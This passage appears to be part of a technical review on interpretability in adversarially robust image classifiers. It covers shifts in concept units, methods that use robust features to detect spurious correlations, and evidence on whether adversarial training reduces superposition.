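In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) used CLIP-Dissect to follow units during training. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs (passes through the data) with PGD attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and another in the same way but without attacks. The unit counts below are for the last group of convolutional layers and are based on Broden's images and concept names.

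| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 94.29% | 83.42% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | close to 0% | 50.00% |
| Colour units | 2 | 30 |
| Dog units | 15 | 1 |
| Car units | 11 | 3 |
| Cat units | 10 | 3 |

The robust network also had fewer object, scene and part units overall. The units of the two networks detected similar concepts early in training but began to diverge after epoch 5. By epoch 10, the standard network had many units that detected the classes it was learning to recognize.

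Khan and colleagues suggest that recognizing objects, scenes and parts often depends on fine detail, which L∞ perturbations easily disrupt, so adversarial training pushes the network towards detecting colour. They think that losing the high-level units may be a major reason robust networks are less accurate. They also consider the robust network's features more general, which could explain Salman and colleagues' finding that robust networks transfer better to new tasks.

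Khan and colleagues report the same pattern in several trained networks, so it is probably not an accident of one training run. But all of these networks were trained on one small dataset, and all the counts come from one labelling method. The counts also depend on the score a unit needs to be classed as interpretable. Khan and colleagues varied that threshold only for a standard network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They also did not include an underfitted network like Zhang and Zhu's. Since the standard network detected similar concepts early in training, the robust one may have more colour units partly because it has learned less.

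### Robust ImageNet networks

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) also found this shift on ImageNet. It used Network Dissection to compare standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with robust versions trained on L2 attacks of size up to 3. The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. The changes were often largest in the later layers.

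The remaining object detectors tended to respond to simpler things. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog units and 13 fewer cat units than the standard one, but 40 more units for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Its extra texture units mostly matched plain patterns such as stripes and bands. If we count every concept with an IoU of at least 0.01, each of its units matched 22.43 concepts on average, compared with 26.07 in the standard network.

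Training on restyled photographs can cause a similar shift. Chen and colleagues also dissected a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles. It had more colour and texture units and fewer object and part units than the standard network. After further training on ordinary photographs, it had fewer texture units and more object and part units again.

Attacks may affect concept detectors more than other units. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, attacked Broden images and measured how much this changed the area each unit marked in a standard ResNet-152. The most sensitive units matched concepts significantly better than randomly chosen units in most tests, especially in the deeper layers. If attacks work largely through object detectors, adversarial training might weaken or replace those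 detectors. Xu and colleagues did not train a robust network to test this.

### Training units to keep their meaning

A unit's label based on ordinary photographs may not hold for adversarial images. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 adversarial images from ImageNet photographs and looked at which ones activated each unit most. On ordinary photographs, one unit in a VGG-16 network seemed to detect bird heads. On adversarial images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds, but not to real birds that the network misclassified as something else. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units respond to patterns that predict a class, whether or not the object is there.

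They then changed the training loss to make units respond more consistently:

$$\alpha L(x,y)+(1-\alpha)L(x^*,y)+\beta\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|_2^2$$

Here *x*\* is the adversarial version of image *x*, and φ gives the activations in the last convolutional layer. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training penalizes only wrong answers on attacked images. Dong and colleagues' loss also includes the unaltered image, and its last term penalizes any change the attack makes to the activations. They added that term because a network can learn to keep its answer stable while its internal activations still change. After training, units responded to similar objects in original and adversarial images.

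A later version, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), measured consistency from the classes of the images that activate a unit. If *p*ᵢ is the share of those images in class *i*, the score is

$$\sum_{i,j} p_i\,a_{ij}\,p_j$$

where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 for identical classes and falls towards 0 as their meanings diverge. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to two unrelated classes scores 0.5. For ResNet-18, the new training raised the average score on adversarial images from 0.0133 to 0.0206. Over all images, the score hardly changed, going from 0.0261 to 0.0251. The method therefore protected what the units already responded to without making them more specific. A unit that responded equally to 38 unrelated classes would also score about 0.026, so even on ordinary images these units were far from specific.

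Dong and colleagues also ran Network Dissection on original and adversarial Broden images. The last two columns add up the results for all six concept categories.

| Network and training | Object units, original | Object units, adversarial | All matched units, original | All matched units, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 17.2% | 10.2% | 38.7% | 28.6% |
| AlexNet, consistent | 16.4% | 11.3% | 42.2% | 35.2% |
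| VGG-16, standard | 34.6% | 6.4% | 62.4% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16, consistent | 30.9% | 17.4% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 33.8% | 6.1% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-18, consistent | 33.8% | 6.8% | 69.8% | 26.7% |

The object detectors of the standard VGG-16 and ResNet-18 mostly failed under attack. The new training kept many of them working in VGG-16 but almost none in ResNet-18, where texture units accounted for most of the gain.

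These networks are only weakly robust. The 2019 version used a one-step attack. Its ResNet-18 classified 27.56% of images correctly under one-step attacks that changed pixels by a single brightness step, compared with 4.41% for the standard network. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 54.01%, down from the standard network's 66.30%. Dong and colleagues compared their networks only with standard ones, so it is unclear how much the activation term adds to ordinary adversarial training.

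### Is a weak match enough?

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold for calling a unit a concept detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that even the best units shown in *Network Dissection* reached only about 0.3, and that up to 37 units in one ResNet matched "airplane". *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) tested units that earlier researchers had called object detectors and found that, as classifiers, they missed many examples of their object or responded to many other things.

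Part of the problem is the measure. Each unit's marked area covers only about 0.5% of all locations, so a unit cannot have a high IoU for a common concept. Broden assigns every pixel one of 11 colours, so each colour covers about 9% of pixels on average. A unit active only on such a colour would have an IoU of at most about 0.055. A unit with a low IoU can also be a useful detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes that could tell airplane photographs from others with 85.6% accuracy (chance is 50%).

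The choice of threshold matters less for comparisons between networks. *Network Dissection* reports that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, although none of those networks was adversarially trained.

A match between a unit and a concept doesn't show what the network uses the unit for, so Bau and colleagues switched off units in a VGG-16 scene classifier. Removing the four units most important for "ski resort" lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Those units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class, out of the layer's 512, lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6%. A few units therefore matter greatly for each class, but Bau and colleagues chose them by their effect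 on accuracy, not by their concept labels.

Chen and colleagues tested networks on pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Robust networks chose the shape about 67% of the time and standard ones about 25%, even though robust networks have more texture detectors. Switching off labelled units showed that texture detectors also helped the networks recognize shapes. In the standard AlexNet, these units mattered almost twice as much for texture as for shape, while in the robust one they mattered about equally for both. Chen and colleagues conclude that one label cannot fully describe a unit's role, and recommend adding simple lines and silhouettes to the list of concepts.

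*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) tests explanations by stitching image patches into a new picture and checking whether the network recognizes the intended class. For explanations from the 40th layer, a standard ResNet-50 recognized the class in 56.3% of the pictures and a robust one in only 22.0%. At the last convolutional layer, the robust network reached 72.8%. It may have scored low at the earlier layer partly because it relies on shape, which stitching destroys. When Chen and colleagues cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares, the standard ResNet-50 still classified 58.04% correctly and the robust one 34.46%.

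Single units may also be the wrong place to look for concepts. *Network Dissection* tested this by replacing an AlexNet layer's units with random combinations of them, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%, so the original units seemed to have a special role in representing concepts. But *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that in a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and inside the blocks of a ResNet-50, mixing the units tended to increase the share that matched a concept. A robust network with few dog units could still represent dogs across several units, as research on superposition would suggest.

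Newer tools may give better labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives a vision-language model both images that activate the unit and contrasting images, which leads to more specific descriptions, such as "cat in carton". *LINE* (2026) refines its labels over several rounds using a language model and an image generator, but if a unit has several meanings, it may explore only one. The comparisons of robust and standard networks by Khan, Chen and Dong all predate these tools. Repeating the comparisons with these tools could show whether a unit labelled "blue" or "striped" responds to something more specific.

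### Less interpretable, or different?

Replacing object detectors with colour detectors tends to lower a network's interpretability score in Network Dissection. The score is the number of different concepts that the units detect, and Broden has only 11 colours, so 30 colour units can add at most 11 to it. The lower score therefore reflects how many names Broden has for each kind of feature. A unit that responds to blue is no harder to understand than one that responds to dogs, and people who saw example photographs predicted the behaviour of units in a robust ResNet-50 about as well as in a standard one. The share of units that matched any concept also rose in Dong and colleagues' networks.

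Losing object detectors matters more when they help explain the network's prediction. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, a dog unit just before the output mostly repeats the prediction "dog", so it explains little. In a scene classifier, units for snow and mountains help explain why the network chose "ski resort". None of these dissections covers an adversarially trained scene classifier.

The evidence therefore suggests that robust networks learn different features more than it suggests that they learn less interpretable ones. Explaining a whole decision may still be harder in a robust network, because the network must combine simpler units to classify an image as "dog", and the units' labels don't show how it combines them.

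## Can the features of robust networks reveal spurious correlations?

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the data without being part of the object, such as the water around a duck. Classifiers learn many of these patterns, and test accuracy rarely reveals them because the test photographs contain the same patterns. Several research groups have used the features of an adversarially trained network to search for them, mainly because visualizations of those features are recognizable. But people usually want to check a standard network, so the approach works only if both networks have learned the same patterns. Tests on standard networks suggest that they often have.

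### Sorting errors by feature

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a tool for finding visual features associated with a classifier's errors. Barlow runs each image through a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3 and records the 2,048 activations in the last layer before the class scores. The classifier being tested can be a different network, in which case the features describe only the images and need not match anything inside the classifier.

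The user chooses a group of images that share either a true label, to find objects the classifier misses, or a predicted label, to find its false alarms. Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier was wrong. It then fits a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that splits the images by the strength of those features. In their evaluation, Singla and colleagues counted a split as useful if the images it isolated had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the group's and accounted for at least 20% of the group's errors.

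To show what a feature responds to, Barlow displays the images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it is active in them, and a "feature attack", a feature visualization that starts from those images. For one feature, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body, tail and face in different photographs. The feature attack added limbs and tails, which suggested that the feature responds to them.

One group consisted of the ImageNet training images that a standard ResNet-50 labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog. The label was wrong for 20.93% of them. The tree split the group by a feature that, judging by its visualizations, responds to dog collars. Images in which that feature was weak had an error rate of 31.84% and accounted for 45.61% of the group's errors. For every 1,000 images in the group, these percentages give the following counts.

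| Collar feature | Images | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 300 | 95 | 31.8% |
| Strong | 700 | 114 | 16.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 209 | 20.9% |

Singla and colleagues suggest adding ridgebacks without collars to the training data, but these numbers don't show that the network uses collars. If ridgebacks in ImageNet wear collars more often than the animals they get confused with, the network's ridgeback labels are more likely to be right on images with collars, even if the network ignores them. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and that causal tests would be valuable, especially when the tested network is not robust.

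Some of these features are part of the object itself. The standard network missed 30.85% of all purses but 41.79% of those without a visible buckle. Because a buckle is part of a purse, Singla and colleagues call this feature "overemphasized" rather than spurious.

### Can people tell what the features are?

In a crowdsourced study, 312 people gave 5,971 answers about visualizations of 1,200 features. For more than 800 features, ratings for ease of description and for confidence both averaged above 3 on a five-point scale. Participants found heatmaps the most useful view in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18%, and both together in 32%.

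People described the features less consistently than these ratings suggest. One feature listed as easy to describe came from the class "scuba diver", and participants called it "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face". Colin and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor indicator of understanding.

Singla and colleagues then asked 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft to examine two groups of errors each. All could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could in both. One noticed that a feature used for seat belts was detecting hair. But the errors came from the robust network, not a standard one, and the researchers had chosen the first group for its easy features.

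The two studies don't show that robust features are easier to understand, because neither included features from a standard network. The feature attack requires a robust network, but heatmaps and top images don't. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, people who saw photographs predicted the responses of units in both kinds of network about equally well.

### Finding spurious features without errors

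A spurious feature that always leads to the right answer causes no errors, so Barlow would miss it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore start with the features that matter most to each class. They average each feature's activation over the images that a robust ResNet-50 assigns to the class, then multiply by the feature's weight in the class score. The product is the feature's average contribution to that score.

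They selected the top five features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 class-feature pairs. Five crowd workers looked at each pair's top images, heatmaps and feature attacks and decided whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious for that class, and otherwise as core. The workers marked 160 pairs as spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious.

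*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the annotation to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious class-feature pairs in 357 classes. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. A feature that responds to mountains, for example, is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot".

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) look for a more serious flaw: "harmful" spurious features, which trigger a class by themselves, with no object of that class in the picture. They also search combinations of features instead of single ones. For each class, they weight the features by their contribution to the class score and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across the class's training images. The class score is then a constant plus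 a contribution from each component.

They visualize a component by starting from a grey image and changing it, within an L2 distance of 30, to raise that component's contribution. For each class, they keep the ten components whose visualizations the network most confidently assigns to that class. A researcher marks a component as spurious if the visualization mainly shows something other than the object, the top five training images consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps fall mostly off the object. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained. One of the components for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the class's training images.

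This method needs a robust network only for the visualization, which would produce meaningless noise on a standard network. Neuhaus and colleagues say that the components and their top training images are in principle enough to identify spurious features. The visualization mainly helps judge whether a feature is harmful, because it shows whether the feature can make the network predict the class when the object is absent.

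The two methods give different results. For 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues studied most closely, the earlier annotation of single features had found nothing spurious. The two projects also used different robust networks and inspected different numbers of features, so the choice of method explains only part of the difference. A class may have a spurious feature even if none has been reported.

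### Do standard networks have the same flaws?

Singla and Feizi tested this by adding random noise to the regions that the robust network's features had marked. If *m* is the heatmap for a feature, scaled between 0 and 1, and *z* is random noise, the altered image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength of the noise. They used the 65 images per class that activated the feature most. In a separate check, crowd workers agreed for 152 of the 160 spurious features that the heatmaps kept marking the same thing across those images.

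A standard ResNet-50 recognized 95.4% of the images of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature. The pattern was similar when the researchers equalized the average size of the noise. This experiment is much better evidence than Barlow's error groups, because the researchers changed the images and measured the standard network's response.

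Averaged over all classes, noise on core regions and noise on spurious regions caused similar drops in four standard networks. This comparison is less reliable because, as Singla, Moayeri and Feizi point out, the two averages came from different sets of images and the core and spurious regions sometimes overlapped.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) used unaltered photographs instead. It ranked the images in each class by how strongly they activated the class's spurious features in a robust network, so otters in water ranked high and otters on land ranked low. It then compared the accuracy of 89 networks on the highest- and lowest-ranked images. All of them did worse on the low-ranked images, and the classes with large accuracy gaps in one network tended to have large gaps in the others. The paper concludes that these biases depend far more on the training data than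 on the training method.

An otter on land may also be harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to water, such as an unusual pose, which would produce similar gaps in every network. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid this problem by using pictures that contain no object of the class. For each of 100 spurious features, they collected 75 photographs, such as pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds. They scored each network by the probability that a random test photograph of the class gets a higher class score than a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1. The table also gives scores after a repair called SpuFix, which removes the spurious components' positive contributions to the class score.

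| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Standard ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |

Bird feeders and similar features thus mislead standard networks too, but less often than they mislead the robust one. The selection of photographs exaggerates both results. Neuhaus and colleagues ranked the candidates by the robust network's component, which favours pictures that fool that network. They also kept a picture only if at least two of four classifiers, three of them standard, assigned it to the class. This guarantees some transfer to those three networks, but not to the standard networks in the table, which were not used in the selection.

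SpuFix gives further evidence of partial transfer. To apply it to a standard network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the robust network's spurious component. Removing this direction improved the score of every standard network in the table, but by much less than removing the spurious component improved the robust network's score.

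Annotations from a robust network can also help train a better standard network. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi trained ResNet-50s on images with random noise added outside the core regions, and penalized input gradients outside those regions. Accuracy on images with such noise rose from 52.02% to 63.86%, and accuracy on unaltered images did not fall.

### Flaws that a robust network exaggerates or misses

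Adversarial training may itself make a network rely more on spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi analysed this in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) using linear regression, where an attack's damage is proportional to the dual norm of the weights. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. For an L2 attack, the dual norm is also the L2 norm, which is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so the attack does less damage when the model uses both features.

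The L1 norm is 1 in both cases, so an L∞ attack gives no reason to use the spurious feature unless its values are larger than the core feature's. If they are twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions with an L1 norm of 0.5.

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained networks with standard ones on five benchmarks. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds, especially those trained with L2 attacks. This matters because Barlow and *Salient ImageNet* both take their features from networks trained this way.

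Singla, Moayeri and Feizi found a similar but smaller difference with a measure called relative core sensitivity:

$$\text{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here *a*_C is accuracy with noise outside the core regions, *a*_S is accuracy with noise on them, and *ā* is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest possible gap between *a*_C and *a*_S for a given *ā*. Dividing by it corrects for some networks being more resistant to noise in general. If *a*_C is 80% and *a*_S is 40%, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The ratio averaged 0.44 for standard ResNets and 0.38 for adversarially trained ones.

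*Spuriosity Rankings* reports the opposite, that adversarially trained networks had the smallest accuracy gaps of all the networks tested. The studies measure reliance on spurious features in different ways, and none explains the conflict. Until someone does, how heavily a robust network relies on a spurious feature is a poor estimate of how heavily a standard network does.

A robust network's features can also fail to reveal a spurious correlation. An attack within an L2 budget of 3 can erase a faint texture spread across the picture. If all the X-rays from one hospital carried such a texture, a standard network could learn to use it, but adversarial training would discourage this. Ilyas and colleagues used relabelled images to show that standard networks can learn from patterns this faint. None of these detection studies planted a faint cue to see whether the method would find it.

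There is indirect evidence that robust features fail to capture some of the errors that standard networks make. When images were grouped by true label and each class's tree had a single split, Barlow found a useful split for 97.7% of classes using the robust network's errors and 59.6% using the standard network's. When images were grouped by predicted label, the figures were 78.7% and 21.1%. Deeper trees closed the gap for true labels but not for predicted ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also reports that ResNets trained in the same way on CIFAR-10 tend to ignore the same changes to an image, but that standard and adversarially trained networks agree less on which changes to ignore.

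Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss cues that have no particular place in the image, such as gender or race, but it does find some of them. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer on a robust ImageNet network's fixed features to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. One feature was active on faces, and the people in the photographs that activated it most differed in race from those in the photographs that activated it least. This suggests that a classifier could associate brown skin with brown hair.

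### Is a robust network necessary?

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, searched for spurious correlations directly in a standard network. They kept the network's features but replaced its final layer with a sparse one, fitted with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A person then only has to inspect a few dozen features per class instead of 2,048.

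They applied this to a standard ResNet-50 and to one trained at an L2 budget of 3. The table shows ImageNet accuracy when the final layer uses all its features, only the ten with the largest weights for each class, or only the remaining features.

| Network and final layer | All features | Top ten | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary layer | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Standard, sparse layer | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
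| Robust, ordinary layer | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% |
| Robust, sparse layer | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |

Ten features explain less of the robust network's behaviour than of the standard network's, with either kind of layer. This is a drawback for methods that inspect only five or ten features per class. The difference was small on a set of ten scene types, where the sparse layer's top ten features were nearly sufficient for both networks. Khan et al. and Chen et al. found that robust networks have fewer object detectors, which may be why these networks need to combine more features to recognize an ImageNet class.

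Wong and colleagues tested whether people can predict the robust network's behaviour from visualizations of its features. Participants saw five features for an unnamed class and chose which of three photographs the network would most strongly assign to it. They were right 63.02% of the time with a sparse final layer and 35.61% with an ordinary one, where guessing would give 33.33%. The visualizations therefore helped little unless the final layer was sparse. The researchers ran no comparable test on the standard network.

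However, they looked for spurious correlations in the standard ResNet-50. Crowd workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described what the photographs had in common, and said whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. This revealed, for example, that the network associated chain-link fences with "ballplayer" and water with "snorkel". Adding a fence or water to other photographs changed the sparse network's prediction to the associated class, and sometimes the original network's too. This experiment analysed a standard network without any robust features, although *Salient ImageNet* describes the method as unable to analyse such networks.

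More recent methods start from a list of possible cues. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for spurious cues in multimodal language models, which take images and text. It uses object detection to find images with and without each cue, and measures how much the cue changes the model's performance. It found that these models are still highly susceptible to such cues in ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The method needs a large and varied set of images in which the cues appear often enough, and it doesn't identify why a model relies on a cue.

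*SpurLens* measures the model in use, so it avoids the question of transfer. But it can find only cues that are on its list and that an object detector can recognize, so it probably won't catch a faint texture either. Features taken from a network can reveal a cue that nobody thought to propose. The two approaches have been applied to different kinds of model, so their published results don't show which finds more flaws.

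## Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Units in robust networks tend to get simpler labels, but a label is useful only if the unit responds to one thing. Many units seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Some researchers think superposition also makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. If so, adversarial training should reduce it, which would help explain why robust networks seem easier to interpret. Experiments on small artificial networks support this idea, but results from image classifiers are mixed.

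### How overlapping features interfere

In this research, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction in its activation space. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so it can represent 100 features only if their directions overlap.

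A later layer can read off how active feature *j* is by projecting the activations *h* onto that feature's direction *v*ⱼ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* and every direction has length 1. The first term is the correct reading. The sum is interference from the other features, and it is zero if their directions are at right angles to *v*ⱼ.

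Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has the direction (0.2, 0.98). If only B is present, with an activation of 1, A still gets a reading of 0.2. The network can remove small errors like this by subtracting 0.4 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This works on ordinary inputs if features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at once.

An attacker can defeat this correction by changing many features slightly. Suppose 99 other features each overlap with A by 0.2, which is about the smallest typical overlap possible for 100 directions in 20 dimensions. If the attacker changes each of them by 0.05 in the direction that raises A's reading, the reading rises by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, and the network responds as if A were present. The whole change has an L2 size of 0.5, and a change of that size to A alone would have raised its reading by only 0.5.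 The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with features in place of pixels.

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that adversarial examples might exploit this interference. Less superposition could also make single units easier to understand, because a layer with enough room can give each feature its own unit. But a layer can also spread features over several units, even when the features are at right angles to each other.

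### Dropping features in a toy network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a network small enough to measure superposition exactly. The network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. The column has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of represented features. Dividing that sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

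Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on features of varying sparsity, because sparser features lead a network to represent more of them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to L2 attacks a tenth the size of the average input. Vulnerability dipped when a network arranged its features in opposite pairs. In such a pair, an active feature pushes its partner's reading below zero, and ReLU sets that reading to zero.

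Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these robust networks represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network as in the standard one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than their superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

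In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of network to find out which features adversarial training removes. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). The weak features represented Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while the standard network dropped no features at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network abandons its non-robust features and so has fewer features to represent.

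The set-up makes this outcome likely. The attack budget was roughly 1 for these inputs, a tenth of their average length, while a weak feature is never larger than 0.2. An attack can therefore swamp any weak feature, and the network loses little by ignoring it. Adversarial training also made the network drop more features when all 100 were equally strong, so the basic effect doesn't depend on some features being weak. However, Elimadi chose sparsity levels at which the effect appears. At sparsities of 0.98 and above, both kinds of network kept every feature.

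If real networks behave this way, a robust network is easier to study partly because it represents fewer features. Researchers could not learn about the features that only the standard network has by inspecting the robust one.

### Superposition is one cause of vulnerability

We would expect adversarial training to reduce superposition only if attacks exploit it. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether they do with a task in which each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. The network has to pass the information through fewer hidden units than there are classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

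The overlaps between classes determine the best attack. If *W*ₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are the directions of the original class and the target class, the most effective L2 perturbation is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, the classes no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attacks at each tested budget failed.

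Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes a model classify a truck as a car also changes the scores for horse, ship and every other class. The researchers used the overlaps between class directions to predict these side effects. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual side effects for narrow layers with different numbers of units per class.

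| Dataset | 0.2 units per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The overlaps between feature directions predict attacks well when the layer is very narrow. On CIFAR-10, when the layer has one unit per class, they predict little, yet attacks still succeed. Those attacks might exploit superposition in earlier layers, which these predictions don't account for, or a different weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Adversarial training could therefore make a network more robust by fixing other weaknesses while leaving superposition unchanged. They did not test how adversarial training affects feature directions and leave that to future work.

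### Measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a longer list *z* and then reconstructs *x* from it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad x'=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Each entry of *z* has its own direction, a column of *W*_dec. Training makes the reconstruction *x′* as close to *x* as possible while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. To keep *z* sparse, some versions penalize the sum of the entries, and others keep only the *k* largest. If the method works, each entry corresponds to one of the network's features.

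Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on Salman and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-18s, one standard and three adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They limited each SAE to 8, 16 or 32 active entries at a time. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. More superposition means more features in total, more of them active at once and more overlap between them, all of which make reconstruction harder. They acknowledge that the error is only a proxy, but say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower it.

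Redundancy between channels is one possible explanation. Suppose each of a layer's 512 channels represents a single feature and varies independently of the others on every image. The layer has no superposition, but an SAE limited to eight entries will reconstruct it badly. If all 512 channels instead rise and fall together, two entries are enough to reconstruct them almost perfectly. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations, which removes differences in scale but not correlations between channels.

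A robust network might have more redundant activations simply because it has learned less. Testing an underfitted standard network of similar accuracy would help rule this out.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many SAE entries were active on adversarial images. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under PGD attacks, which fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features. But it rose only to 128 under one-step attacks. The increase under PGD may also have occurred because an SAE needs more entries to reconstruct activations unlike those in its training data.

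### Networks that gain features

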